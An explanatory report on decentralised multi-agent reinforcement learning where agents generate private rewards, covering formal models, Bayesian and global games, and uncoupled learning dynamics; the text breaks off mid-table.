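# Agents with private, self-generated rewards in decentralised multi-agent learning

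## What is a private, self-generated reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's actions affect what the others observe and the rewards they receive. Researchers usually decide what counts as success and code it into the environment as a reward, and they often give every agent the same reward. This report covers a less common arrangement, in which each agent generates its own reward and cannot see the other agents' rewards.

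The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function R. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It learns by changing the policy to increase the average value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent receives a reward for each transition it goes through but has no access to the function that produces those rewards. For example, a backgammon program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss can learn to win without access to the scoring rule.

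In textbook reinforcement learning, a "critic" in the environment supplies the reward. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, observed that an animal's critic is in its head, and so split the environment into an external part, the world, and an internal part, which contains the motivational system and turns sensations into reward. Their test agent lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out if the bell rang in the dark while the music played. When a light or a sound changed, the internal critic issued a reward proportional to 1 − p, where p was the probability that the agent's learned model had assigned to the change. As the model improved, the reward shrank, and the agent moved on to events that were harder to bring about.

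A private, self-generated reward is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes inside itself and which neither the environment nor a designer's task supplies. For example, an agent might reward itself for finding something new or for keeping an energy level near a set point. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it more strictly as a reward computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without hidden properties of the environment. Neither definition separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward sharply. Chentanez and colleagues note that even a pat on the head becomes a reward only after the agent's internal part has processed it, so where a reward is computed is not enough to classify it. Designers also still influence intrinsic rewards. In the playroom experiment, the researchers hardwired changes of light and sound as the events worth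 noticing. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, call the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation "a murky and controversial subject". This ambiguity probably matters little for multi-agent learning, because each agent carries its own source of reward, and adding a second agent to the same room adds a second source.

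### Several agents in one environment

The general model for this situation is the partially observable Markov game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it as a tuple ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩:

- I is a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the set of states, and b₀ the probability distribution of the first one.
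- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a contains one action from each agent.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and to the joint observation o.
- Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward function of agent i.

At each stage, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation and reward. No agent sees the state, so a policy must choose actions based on the agent's history of observations and actions. Rᵢ depends on the joint action, so the other agents' actions affect an agent's reward even if it cares nothing for them. The 2004 paper calls this model a "partially observable stochastic game", and *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) lists both names for it.

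With one agent, the tuple reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent can summarise its history as a belief, a probability for each state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that this is not enough with two agents, because the second agent's next action depends on observations the first has not seen. The first agent therefore needs a joint belief about the state and the second agent's history, and the second agent's beliefs about the first matter in turn.

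His smallest example shows how much this can lower the reward, even when the agents want the same thing. A victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right with probability 0.8, and each must enter a door without consulting the other. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a negative amount if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could average 6. If splitting up scores −2, the rescuers do best to follow their signals, which averages 5.36. If it scores −20, following the signals averages −0.4, so they do better to agree beforehand to enter the same door whatever their signals, which averages 0.

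The rescuers share one reward function, so their problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) in the strict sense. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the model with a single reward function, R, for the whole team and give two robots pushing a box as a typical case. They also prove that planning over a finite horizon is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even though the agents share a reward.

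Some papers use the term "Dec-POMDP" more loosely. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a model with a set of individual rewards, which is strictly a partially observable Markov game. The distinction matters because there is a best joint policy when all agents share one reward function R, even if nobody can compute it, but no agreed best policy when their reward functions rank joint policies differently.

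### Internal, private, divergent

The tuple includes a reward function for every agent, but it does not specify where each function is computed, who knows it, or whether the agents' functions favour the same outcomes. Discussions of self-generated reward often conflate these three questions.

Two survey robots might run the same published program, which adds a point whenever a new square appears on their shared map. Each computes its reward on board, so the reward is internal. Each also has the other's formula, and any outcome that is good for one is equally good for the other.

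Agents' rewards can be private even when they come from outside and are identical. For example, a foreman might give two porters sealed envelopes, each promising ten pounds if the piano reaches the third floor. These rewards are private because neither porter knows what the other's envelope contains.

The battle of the sexes, a standard example in game theory, shows how rewards can diverge without being private. Two people choose between the opera and the football. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the football, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they go separately, both get nothing. Even when both people know all these payoffs, they rank the two outcomes where they go together in opposite order.

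Two agents' rewards diverge when their reward functions rank joint outcomes differently. This can happen even if the agents run the same program. If each earns a point for eating the last apple itself, they want incompatible outcomes. Conversely, if one agent's reward for every outcome is twice the other's, their reward functions differ but their preferences are the same.

The literature also includes rewards that are private without being internal. In the multi-goal Markov game that Nisioti and colleagues describe, a supervisor assigns each agent a goal gₙ that only that agent knows, and a common formula R(s, a, gₙ) turns the goal into reward. Whether these rewards differ between agents depends on the goals the supervisor assigns. In the same paper, they describe an intrinsic reward function as internal to the agent "and, thus, may differ across agents". "May" is accurate because an internal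 reward makes secrecy easy and disagreement possible, but doesn't by itself produce either.

### Agents that set their own goals

Some intrinsic rewards, such as the playroom agent's reward for surprise, involve no goal. Colas and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge-based motivation, which rewards an agent for how its experience compares with its predictions, from competence-based motivation, which rewards it for solving problems it has set itself. The second kind needs a definition of a goal, which they give as a pair g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact code for the goal, such as target coordinates or a sentence, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. A goal-conditioned policy takes both the current state and the goal code as input, so one network can learn to fetch either the red key or the green one, depending on the goal code.

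An agent that generates its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them is autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". In each training loop, the agent observes the starting state, draws a goal, acts on it for an episode, and stores the resulting transitions. It then computes its own rewards for stored transitions, often relabelling a failed attempt as a success at some other goal, and updates its policy. It may also update its goal-sampling distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which it draws the next goal. Simple agents choose among ready-made goal codes and reward functions, while more complex agents also learn the codes and functions themselves.

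How far a reward counts as "self-generated" depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Colas and colleagues use the example of Agent57, a game-playing algorithm that chooses how to weigh intrinsic against extrinsic reward at the start of each training episode. Its creators presented this as a technique for shaping reward from outside the agent. Colas and colleagues argue that if the boundary includes the mechanism that makes this choice, the same code is an autotelic agent choosing its own reward function.

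For a single autotelic agent the environment is a Markov decision process with the reward function deleted, and the task is to build up a repertoire of skills in it. Nisioti and colleagues extended this to groups as the Decentralized Intrinsically Motivated Skills Acquisition Problem, or Dec-IMSAP. Its tuple is

(N, S, {Oₙ}, {Aₙ}, T, {Rₙᵍ}, {Dₙ(G)}).

The first five entries are familiar: the agents, the states, each agent n's observations and actions, and the transition function. The two new entries are each agent's reward function Rₙᵍ, which replaces the single Rₙ and depends on the goal the agent is pursuing, and each agent's own goal-sampling distribution Dₙ over the goal space G.

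| Model | Reward | Who sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-POMDP, strict sense | One R for the whole team | The designer, through R |
| Partially observable Markov game | One Rᵢ per agent | Left open |
| Multi-goal Markov game | One formula R(s, a, gₙ), one goal per agent | A supervisor; only agent n knows gₙ |
| Dec-IMSAP | One Rₙᵍ per agent, conditioned on the goal | Each agent, by drawing from Dₙ(G) |

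At the start of each training episode, every agent draws a goal and acts to maximise its own reward for it. The other agents cannot directly observe that goal. Some goals require cooperation, such as opening a door with two locks when each agent can carry only one key. Two agents that draw different doors will get in each other's way. In the paper's experiments on two-player navigation tasks, agents drew goals at random from a fixed list. After training, the evaluators assign both agents the same goal, so training on self-chosen goals is a way to prepare agents for assigned ones.

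The Dec-IMSAP has a fairly mild form of privacy because it makes the strong assumption that all agents have the same goal space G and know it. An agent doesn't know which goal another agent has chosen, but it knows which goals are possible. This might not hold if agents truly generated their own rewards, since one agent could pursue a goal that another has no way to represent.

### Equilibrium, common knowledge and who does the training

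When no joint policy is best for everyone, game theorists ask which joint behaviour is stable. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both therefore defect, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. In the battle of the sexes, both players going to the opera is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a pair of randomised strategies that gives each player only 2/3 on average.

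In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a joint action at random and sends each agent a signal showing only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. A traffic light works this way. Garrido-Merchán works through the game of chicken, where two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, a driver who goes straight against a swerver gets 7 and leaves the swerver 2, and two who go straight get 0. Suppose the device signals both drivers to swerve half the time, and otherwise picks one of them, with equal probability, to go straight while the other swerves. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve can expect 14/3 from either action, and so has no reason to disobey. Their combined payoff averages 10.5, compared with at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

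Both definitions test each agent only against its own reward, so an agent that can see how the others behave can check whether it wants to deviate without knowing their rewards. When agents must work out an equilibrium in advance, theorists commonly assume that the game, including its rewards, is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the foreman reads both envelopes aloud to the two porters, their contents become common knowledge. If each porter secretly steams open the other's envelope, each knows both rewards, but neither knows that the other knows. These further levels of knowledge matter when a player discards a strategy because an opponent would never choose the move that justifies it, as in the elimination procedure that Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues build on. The player is then relying on the opponent's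 rationality, and on the opponent relying on the player's.

Agents can also reach stable behaviour by learning, without such reasoning, and the information each learner gets then matters. In decentralised learning, every agent updates its policy using only its own observations, actions and rewards, as two delivery robots from rival firms might when they share a pavement. In centralised training, the learning procedure can pool information across agents even if each later acts alone. For example, two warehouse robots might practise in one simulator that has access to both cameras. Garrido-Merchán lists centralised training as a standard response to non-stationarity, which means that an agent's learning problem keeps shifting while its partners learn. A critic that conditions on every agent's actions can separate changes in a partner's behaviour from changes in the environment. Pooling the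 rewards as well requires a trainer with access to all of them. The supervisor of a multi-goal Markov game has that access because it assigned the goals, even though the agents cannot see one another's. If each agent generates its own reward and reveals it to nobody, a trainer can pool only the agents' behaviour.

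## What is lost because rewards are unknown, and what because they differ?

### Harsanyi's types

Two firms compete on price, and each knows its own costs but not its rival's. Each firm's best price depends on what the other will charge, so it has to form an expectation about the other's payoff function. John Harsanyi used this example to introduce what is now called a Bayesian game. Harsanyi (1967) explains in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that these expectations lead to an infinite regress. Player 1's choice depends on what it believes about player 2's payoffs, on what it believes player 2 believes about player 1's payoffs, and so on. With n players, each has to form n − 1 expectations at the first level and (n − 1)² at the second.

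Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery in which nature draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution, R*, before play starts. A player's type fixes its payoff function and how much it knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know R*, so each can work out how likely every type of opponent is. The higher levels of belief follow from the same distribution. The players lack information only about a chance move inside a game whose rules they all know. An equilibrium assigns an action to every type such that no type gains by choosing differently.

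This works only if the players' beliefs are "consistent", meaning that they are all conditional probabilities taken from one distribution, R*. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* shows that R* is essentially unique in consistent games, and distinguishes these from inconsistent games, where no such distribution exists.

### A joint task with private values

A small example shows how much agents can lose when they share a prior but not their rewards. Two robots must each decide whether to join in clearing a blocked corridor. If both join, robot i receives its private value vᵢ, the reward it generates for the cleared corridor minus its effort. If it joins alone it receives vᵢ − 1, and if it stays out it receives 0. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, write the same payoffs for two investors:

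| | Agent 2 joins | Agent 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 joins** | v₁, v₂ | v₁ − 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 stays out** | 0, v₂ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose nature draws the two values independently and uniformly between −0.5 and 1.5, and both agents know this. If an agent expects its partner to join with probability q, joining is worth qv + (1 − q)(v − 1), which simplifies to v − (1 − q). The agent therefore joins when v exceeds 1 − q, so its strategy is a cutoff. A partner with cutoff c joins with probability (1.5 − c)/2, and the best cutoff against it is 1 − (1.5 − c)/2 = 0.25 + c/2. In equilibrium this must hold in both directions:

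c₁ = 0.25 + c₂/2 and c₂ = 0.25 + c₁/2.

The only solution is c₁ = c₂ = 0.5, so each agent joins only if its value exceeds 0.5.

The agents could also reach this answer by eliminating bad choices. An agent with a value below 0 never joins, and one with a value above 1 always does. Each agent can therefore infer that its partner will join with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so it stays out if its own value is below 0.25 and joins if it is above 0.75. Repeating the argument moves these bounds to 0.375 and 0.625. The undecided interval halves at every step and shrinks towards 0.5. Each step requires the shared prior and one more level of belief about the partner's reasoning.

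With the equilibrium in hand, the possible draws fall into four cases:

| Values | Share of draws | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both above 0.5 | 25% | Both join |
| Both above 0, but not both above 0.5 | 31.25% | Both would gain from joining together, but at least one stays out |
| One above 0, the other below | 37.5% | One would gain from joining together and the other would lose |
| Both below 0 | 6.25% | Neither would gain, and neither joins |

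The 31.25% is lost because the agents don't know each other's rewards. Suppose one agent has a value of 1.2 and the other 0.3. Both would rather clear the corridor together than leave it blocked. But the agent with 0.3 has an even chance of being alone if it joins, so joining is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 to it, and it stays out. Its partner joins alone and gets 0.2 instead of 1.2. If both values were common knowledge, the agent with 1.2 would join whatever its partner did, and the agent with 0.3 would know this and join too.

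Common knowledge guarantees this repair only when one of the values is above 1, which happens in 12.5% of all draws. In the remaining 18.75%, both values lie between 0 and 1. Joining together and staying out together are then both equilibria of the game with known values, so the agents still have to settle on the better one.

Publishing the values does not resolve real divergence, which accounts for the 37.5%. With values of 1.2 and −0.3, the second agent would rather leave the corridor blocked, and knowing its partner's value doesn't change that. But the two values add up to 0.9, so if the first agent paid the second 0.5, both would come out ahead. Side payments could in principle repair 31.25% of all draws. The share lost to ignorance is also 31.25%, but it consists of different draws. In the other 6.25%, the loser would lose more than the winner gained, so the pair does better to leave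 the corridor blocked.

Average payoffs account for the size of each miss, which counting draws ignores. In the private-value equilibrium, the pair earns 0.5 in total. If the values were common knowledge and the agents always picked the better equilibrium, the pair would earn 0.875. A planner who maximised the sum of the two payoffs would reach about 1.04. By this measure, the pair loses 0.375 because rewards are unknown and about 0.17 because they differ. Even if agents with known values always settled on the worse equilibrium, they would average 0.625, which is still more than they earn when values are private.

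These proportions depend on the distribution. If the values ran from −1 to 1, the same calculation would give a cutoff of 1. Neither agent would ever join, although in a quarter of the draws both would gain from joining.

### When the agents do not share a prior

The analysis so far assumes that both agents know the distribution of values. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the usual way to picture this assumption, as though nature drew the players at random from populations whose proportions of types everyone knows. A firm that has watched its industry for years may know roughly what those proportions are. The assumption is much harder to justify for agents that generate their own rewards. If two laboratories build robots with unrelated internal reward functions, there is no obvious population from which nature drew them, and no reason for both robots to assume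 the same one. The Dec-IMSAP model of the previous section assumes that all agents know the goal space, but this gives them only the list of possible goals, not their probabilities.

A modest error in the prior can make agents join together much less often. Suppose the values run from −0.5 to 1.5, but both agents assume that they run from −1 to 1. Both then use a cutoff of 1, and they join together in 6.25% of draws instead of 25%. If their assumptions also differ from each other, each agent has to guess what the other assumes, and the regress that Harsanyi removed comes back.

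Agents might learn the missing prior from experience. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1996) studies when they can, using self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. If the players see everyone's actions and nature's draw after each round, every self-confirming equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium with a common prior. If they see less, false beliefs can persist. In one of the paper's examples, a player who is sometimes "timid" stays out of a gamble because it falsely believes the gamble always goes badly when it is timid. Because it stays out, it never sees the evidence against this belief.

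Private rewards are the part of nature's draw that the other agents do not see. Not seeing them does little harm in the joint task, because an agent's payoff depends on what its partner does and not on why. Suppose two agents start with the mistaken cutoff of 1, each expecting the other never to join. Each then sees the other join in 25% of rounds, and the best cutoff against such a partner is 0.75. Once both use that cutoff, each joins in 37.5% of rounds and the best cutoff falls to 0.625. It continues to fall towards 0.5 without either agent needing to learn the distribution of the other's values.

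That recovery requires each agent to see whether its partner joined, even in rounds when the agent itself stayed out. It also requires nature to keep drawing from the same distribution, which is the basic case that Dekel and colleagues analyse. The playroom agent described earlier would break this condition, since its reward for an event shrank as it learned to predict the event. A partner counting how often such an agent joined would be averaging over outdated rewards.

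### Almost common knowledge

The joint task is far from common knowledge, since each agent knows nothing about the other's value except its distribution. Two older results show that even players who fall only slightly short of common knowledge can end up in a different equilibrium from the one they would reach with it.

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) considers two players who face one of two coordination games, when only one of them learns which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with players named Lizzi and Joanna. With probability 0.51 they do best if both choose action A, and with probability 0.49 they do best if both choose B. A player who chooses B alone loses more than she would gain if both chose it. Lizzi learns which game they are in. If it is the B game, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's,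 Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

If Lizzi's computer sent nothing, she knows they are in the A game and chooses A. If Joanna's sent nothing, either they are in the A game (probability 0.51) or Lizzi's message was lost (0.49ε), so Joanna chooses A as well. Suppose Lizzi's computer sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, with probability ε, or Joanna's reply was, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna chooses A. So Lizzi thinks Joanna will more likely than not choose A, and she chooses A too, although she knows they are in the B game. The same reasoning applies to Joanna after one message, to Lizzi after two, and so on. With ε at 1%,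 the computers exchange about a hundred messages on average in the B game, and the players still choose A. If the game were common knowledge, they could both choose B.

*Faulty Communication* extends the result to groups of more than two agents and to more realistic message timing, so the result does not depend on the peculiar timing of the original setup.

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In a global game, the payoffs are random and each player observes them with a little noise. Morris and Shin present an example from that work which has the payoffs of the joint task, except that one value θ applies to both players. Player i sees xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent errors. If both players knew θ exactly, any value between 0 and 1 would allow two equilibria, one where both join and one where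 both stay out. With noise, the only strategy that survives elimination is to join if the signal exceeds 1/2. A player whose signal equals the partner's cutoff thinks the partner's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. It therefore expects the partner to join half the time, so joining breaks even at a signal of 1/2.

The cutoff stays at 1/2 however small the noise is. In the limit, players choose the risk-dominant action, the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Suppose both signals are 0.4 and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.006. By Morris and Shin's formula, each player is at least 99% sure that θ exceeds 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of it, and so on for ten levels. Common knowledge that θ exceeded 0.2 would make joining together an equilibrium. Without that common knowledge, both stay out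 and each misses a payoff of about 0.4.

All of that loss comes from ignorance, because both players receive the same θ and want the same thing. The same is true of Lizzi and Joanna. In the joint task, each agent knows its own value perfectly, but the values are independent and can have opposite signs. The cutoff there is also 0.5, but only because 0.5 is the median of the values I assumed would be drawn. If their range moved up by 0.2, the cutoff would drop to 0.3. In the global game, the cutoff comes from the closeness of the two signals and is the same at any noise level.

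*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* reports that experiments with people give the theory some support. The main doubt is whether agents who interact continue to lack common knowledge. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* reports the objection that interaction often produces public information, such as market prices, which players can use to coordinate. Without such information, an agent that privately infers its partner's reward, even very accurately, may still lack the shared certainty it needs to act on what it has inferred.

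Learning agents can also use common knowledge. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) studies teams that share one reward. If two agents can see each other and know each other's fields of view, they have common knowledge of each other's positions, and a shared random seed lets them choose the same joint action without communicating. In a small matrix game, adding noise to the observations reduced performance gradually, not abruptly as in the electronic mail game. But these agents trained centrally on a single reward, so none of them had to infer whether a partner preferred a different outcome.

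### Learning under uncertain incentives

In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained independent learners that were unsure how far their interests coincided. Their agents played a two-player public goods game. Each player has 4 coins and either keeps them or contributes them to a pot, which the game multiplies by a factor f and splits equally. A contributor gets back 2f coins from its own contribution, so contributing benefits the individual only if f exceeds 2, but benefits the pair whenever f exceeds 1. At f = 0.5, both do better if both keep their coins. At f = 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does, but if only one contributes, that player gets 3 and the other gets 7. At f = 3.5, contributing is best whatever the other player does.

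Ten agents, each with a small neural network that learned from its own rewards, met in random pairs for 200 rounds at a time, with f drawn between 0.5 and 3.5. Each agent saw the true f plus its own random error, which had a standard deviation of 2. That is a lot of noise for a range only 3 wide, and an agent in the f = 3.5 game would see a value below 2 about 23% of the time.

They then tested two remedies. One was a reputation, good or bad, which each agent could see before playing its partner. An agent earned a good reputation by contributing with a partner in good standing or by keeping its coins against one in bad standing. The other was an intrinsic reward equal to the payoff the agent would get from playing against itself at the f it had observed. This made up 90% of the agent's total reward, and the game payoff only 10%. The table gives the average share of contributing choices over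 20 runs:

| f | No noise | Noise | Noise, reputation | Noise, intrinsic reward | Noise, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Noise cut contributions at f = 3.5 from 98% to 40%. This drop can't be attributed solely to not knowing the partner's incentives. Because f enters both players' payoffs, the noise also hides an agent's own, and at f = 3.5 an agent that knew its own payoff would contribute regardless of its partner's incentives. The fall at f = 1.5 is also hard to interpret, because self-interested players should keep their coins there, and simpler learners in the same study did so without noise. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the 78% contribution rate at f = 1.5 may reflect the learning algorithm, which has no guarantee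 of reaching an equilibrium, or a spillover from the many games in which contributing gives the higher payoff.

Some of the loss also comes from poor learning, because the noisy learners made bad use of the information they had. Since f is uniform with a mean of 2, an agent maximising its own game payoff should contribute whenever it observes a value above 2. It would then contribute about 77% of the time at f = 3.5, 40% at 1.5, 31% at 1.0 and 23% at 0.5. The noisy learners contributed much less often than this at every f.

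The intrinsic reward brought them close to those rates, but it did so by making contributing more attractive at every value of f. An agent playing against a copy of itself earns 4f by contributing and 4 by keeping its coins, so contributing looks better once the observed f exceeds 1. This helped at f = 3.5 but hurt at f = 0.5, where two contributors end up with 2 coins each instead of 4.

Reputation also raised contributions, but the rule for updating reputations applied only when the true f was at least 1, and the agents never saw the true f. If f stood for rewards that agents generate privately, nobody could apply this rule. Some experiments also included "steering agents", which follow the norm by a fixed rule and do not learn. When these made up 90% of the population, contributions reached 100% at f = 3.5, but they also rose to 45% at f = 0.5. Adding the intrinsic reward reduced contributions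 at f = 0.5 to 13%.

Both players in this game have the same f, so the experiment is closer to a global game than to the joint task. To measure what agents lose by not knowing a partner's reward, researchers would have to give each agent its own f, show it that value exactly, and hide its partner's value.

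## Can agents that know only their own rewards learn to reach an equilibrium?

An agent that sees how the others behave and knows its own payoffs can tell when it has no reason to leave a Nash equilibrium, but reaching one is harder. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no learning rule of a broad and natural kind is guaranteed to lead agents with only this information to an equilibrium. They studied a single game with fixed payoffs, without the changing states of a Markov game.

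### Uncoupled dynamics

Suppose that n players adjust their mixed strategies continuously. Write xᵢ for player i's strategy, uᵢ for its payoff function, and x for everyone's strategies together. A deterministic learning rule gives the direction and speed at which each strategy moves:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; u₁, …, uₙ).

The dynamics are uncoupled if the other players' payoff functions drop out:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

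Player i may respond to the others' current strategies in any way, and may use its whole payoff function uᵢ, including payoffs for outcomes that have never occurred. But if uᵢ and each player's current strategy are the same in two games, player i must move the same way in both.

No uncoupled dynamics of this form converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when each game has only one equilibrium. This theorem assumes that F is smooth and depends only on the current strategies, which excludes randomness, memory and a clock. It also requires strong stability, meaning that play returns to the equilibrium at an exponential rate after a small push. The failure occurs in any family of games that includes all those within some tiny distance of one particular game, so a rule can fail even if its users know one another's payoffs to several decimal places.

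The result depends on agents not knowing each other's payoffs. The rule dx/dt = x* − x, where x* is the equilibrium of the game, converges to x* from any starting point, but computing x* requires knowing every agent's payoffs.

### The three-player proof

Hart and Mas-Colell prove the theorem with a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players sit in a circle, with player 3 followed by player 1, and each chooses A or B. Each wants to differ from the next player. Player i gets aᵢ for playing A when the next player plays B, 1 for playing B when the next player plays A, and 0 for a match. In Jordan's original game, every aᵢ is 1.

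Let xᵢ be the probability that player i plays A. No equilibrium has a player choosing one action for certain, so each player must be indifferent between its two actions. Player 3 is indifferent when a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, which gives

x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃).

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends entirely on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 doesn't know. Player 1's own payoffs determine player 2's equilibrium strategy. In the equilibrium of Jordan's game, all three players choose A half the time.

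If player 1 drifts to 0.52 while the others stay at 0.5, it should move back in Jordan's game. But if a₃ were 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083, then (0.52, 0.5, 0.5) would be the equilibrium, and a rule that converges to equilibrium would have to leave player 1 at 0.52. Player 1 has the same payoffs and observes the same things in both games, so the rule must also leave it at 0.52 in Jordan's game.

The same argument works for any value near 0.5, so player 1's speed is zero all along that line. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how each player's speed responds to a small change in each strategy. Its first diagonal entry, the effect of player 1's strategy on player 1's own speed, is therefore 0, and by symmetry the other two diagonal entries are also 0. The diagonal entries add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or die away. Stability requires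 every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, and such numbers can't add up to zero. So the equilibrium is not stable, which contradicts the assumption that play converges to it in the required way.

A familiar learning rule shows what happens instead. In gradient play, each player shifts probability towards whichever action currently pays more. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the players' distances from 0.5, then near the equilibrium

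dw₁/dt = −w₂, dw₂/dt = −w₃, dw₃/dt = −w₁.

The eigenvalues are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i. The pair with positive real parts makes play spiral outwards, away from the equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell's proof uses only the fact that the players' learning rules are uncoupled. It doesn't require the players to be rational, so they might follow their best responses, imitate one another or deliberately lower their own payoffs. Results going back to Lloyd Shapley in 1964 had shown that various payoff-improving rules can fail to converge. Those rules were all uncoupled, so their failure need not be due to the way they pursue payoff.

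The same problem arises with two players and without randomised strategies. In their other example, two players each choose a point in a disc, and each wants to be close to a certain function of the other's point. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre, and a player who left it while the other stayed would do strictly worse. But if one player is slightly off centre, the other's best response is twice as far from the centre. An uncoupled rule must move the other player towards that best response, because it would be that player's equilibrium choice in some other game where that player has the same payoffs.

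*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies a weaker kind of stability than a return to equilibrium, in which play that starts near a mixed equilibrium stays near it but need not converge to it. Of the paper's two example two-player games, the learning dynamics are stable in this sense only in the one whose equilibrium is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make both players strictly better off. Private rewards might therefore be less of an obstacle to stability when the equilibrium has this property.

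### Correlated equilibria and special games

The obstacle disappears if the agents aim for a correlated equilibrium, like the one a traffic light produces. Several uncoupled rules are known to lead to such equilibria. In regret matching, the best known of them, an agent calculates how much more it would have earned by playing B every time it played A. It then switches from A to B with a probability proportional to that regret. If every agent does this, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Their behaviour becomes correlated without an external signal because they all react to the same history.

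Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", which says that coordination must be in either the equilibrium concept or the dynamics. Players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, so the learning process has to supply the coordination, and the uncoupled processes they study can't always do so.

Uncoupled rules can also be guaranteed to reach Nash equilibria in some special classes of game, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. For zero-sum games, *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) describes simple dynamics that converge rapidly to an approximate equilibrium. In a potential game, a single function tracks how much either player gains by changing its action. The simplest case is a team with one shared reward.

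These exceptions help agents with private rewards less than they seem to because, as Hart and Mas-Colell note, knowing that a game belongs to such a class gives a player information about the other's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, a player that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, which are the same numbers with the sign reversed. Two agents that each generate their own rewards would need a reason to believe they were exact rivals or teammates before relying on these results.

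### Random search with a short memory

If the agents may also randomise, they could try actions at random until they hit an equilibrium and then stop. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because each agent can tell only whether its own action is a best response and so cannot recognise an equilibrium alone. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, worked out how much memory agents need to solve this problem when they act in rounds, see everyone's actions after each round, and know only their own payoffs.

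Remembering one round is not enough in general, even for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. Consider this game, where player 1 chooses the row:

| | γ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
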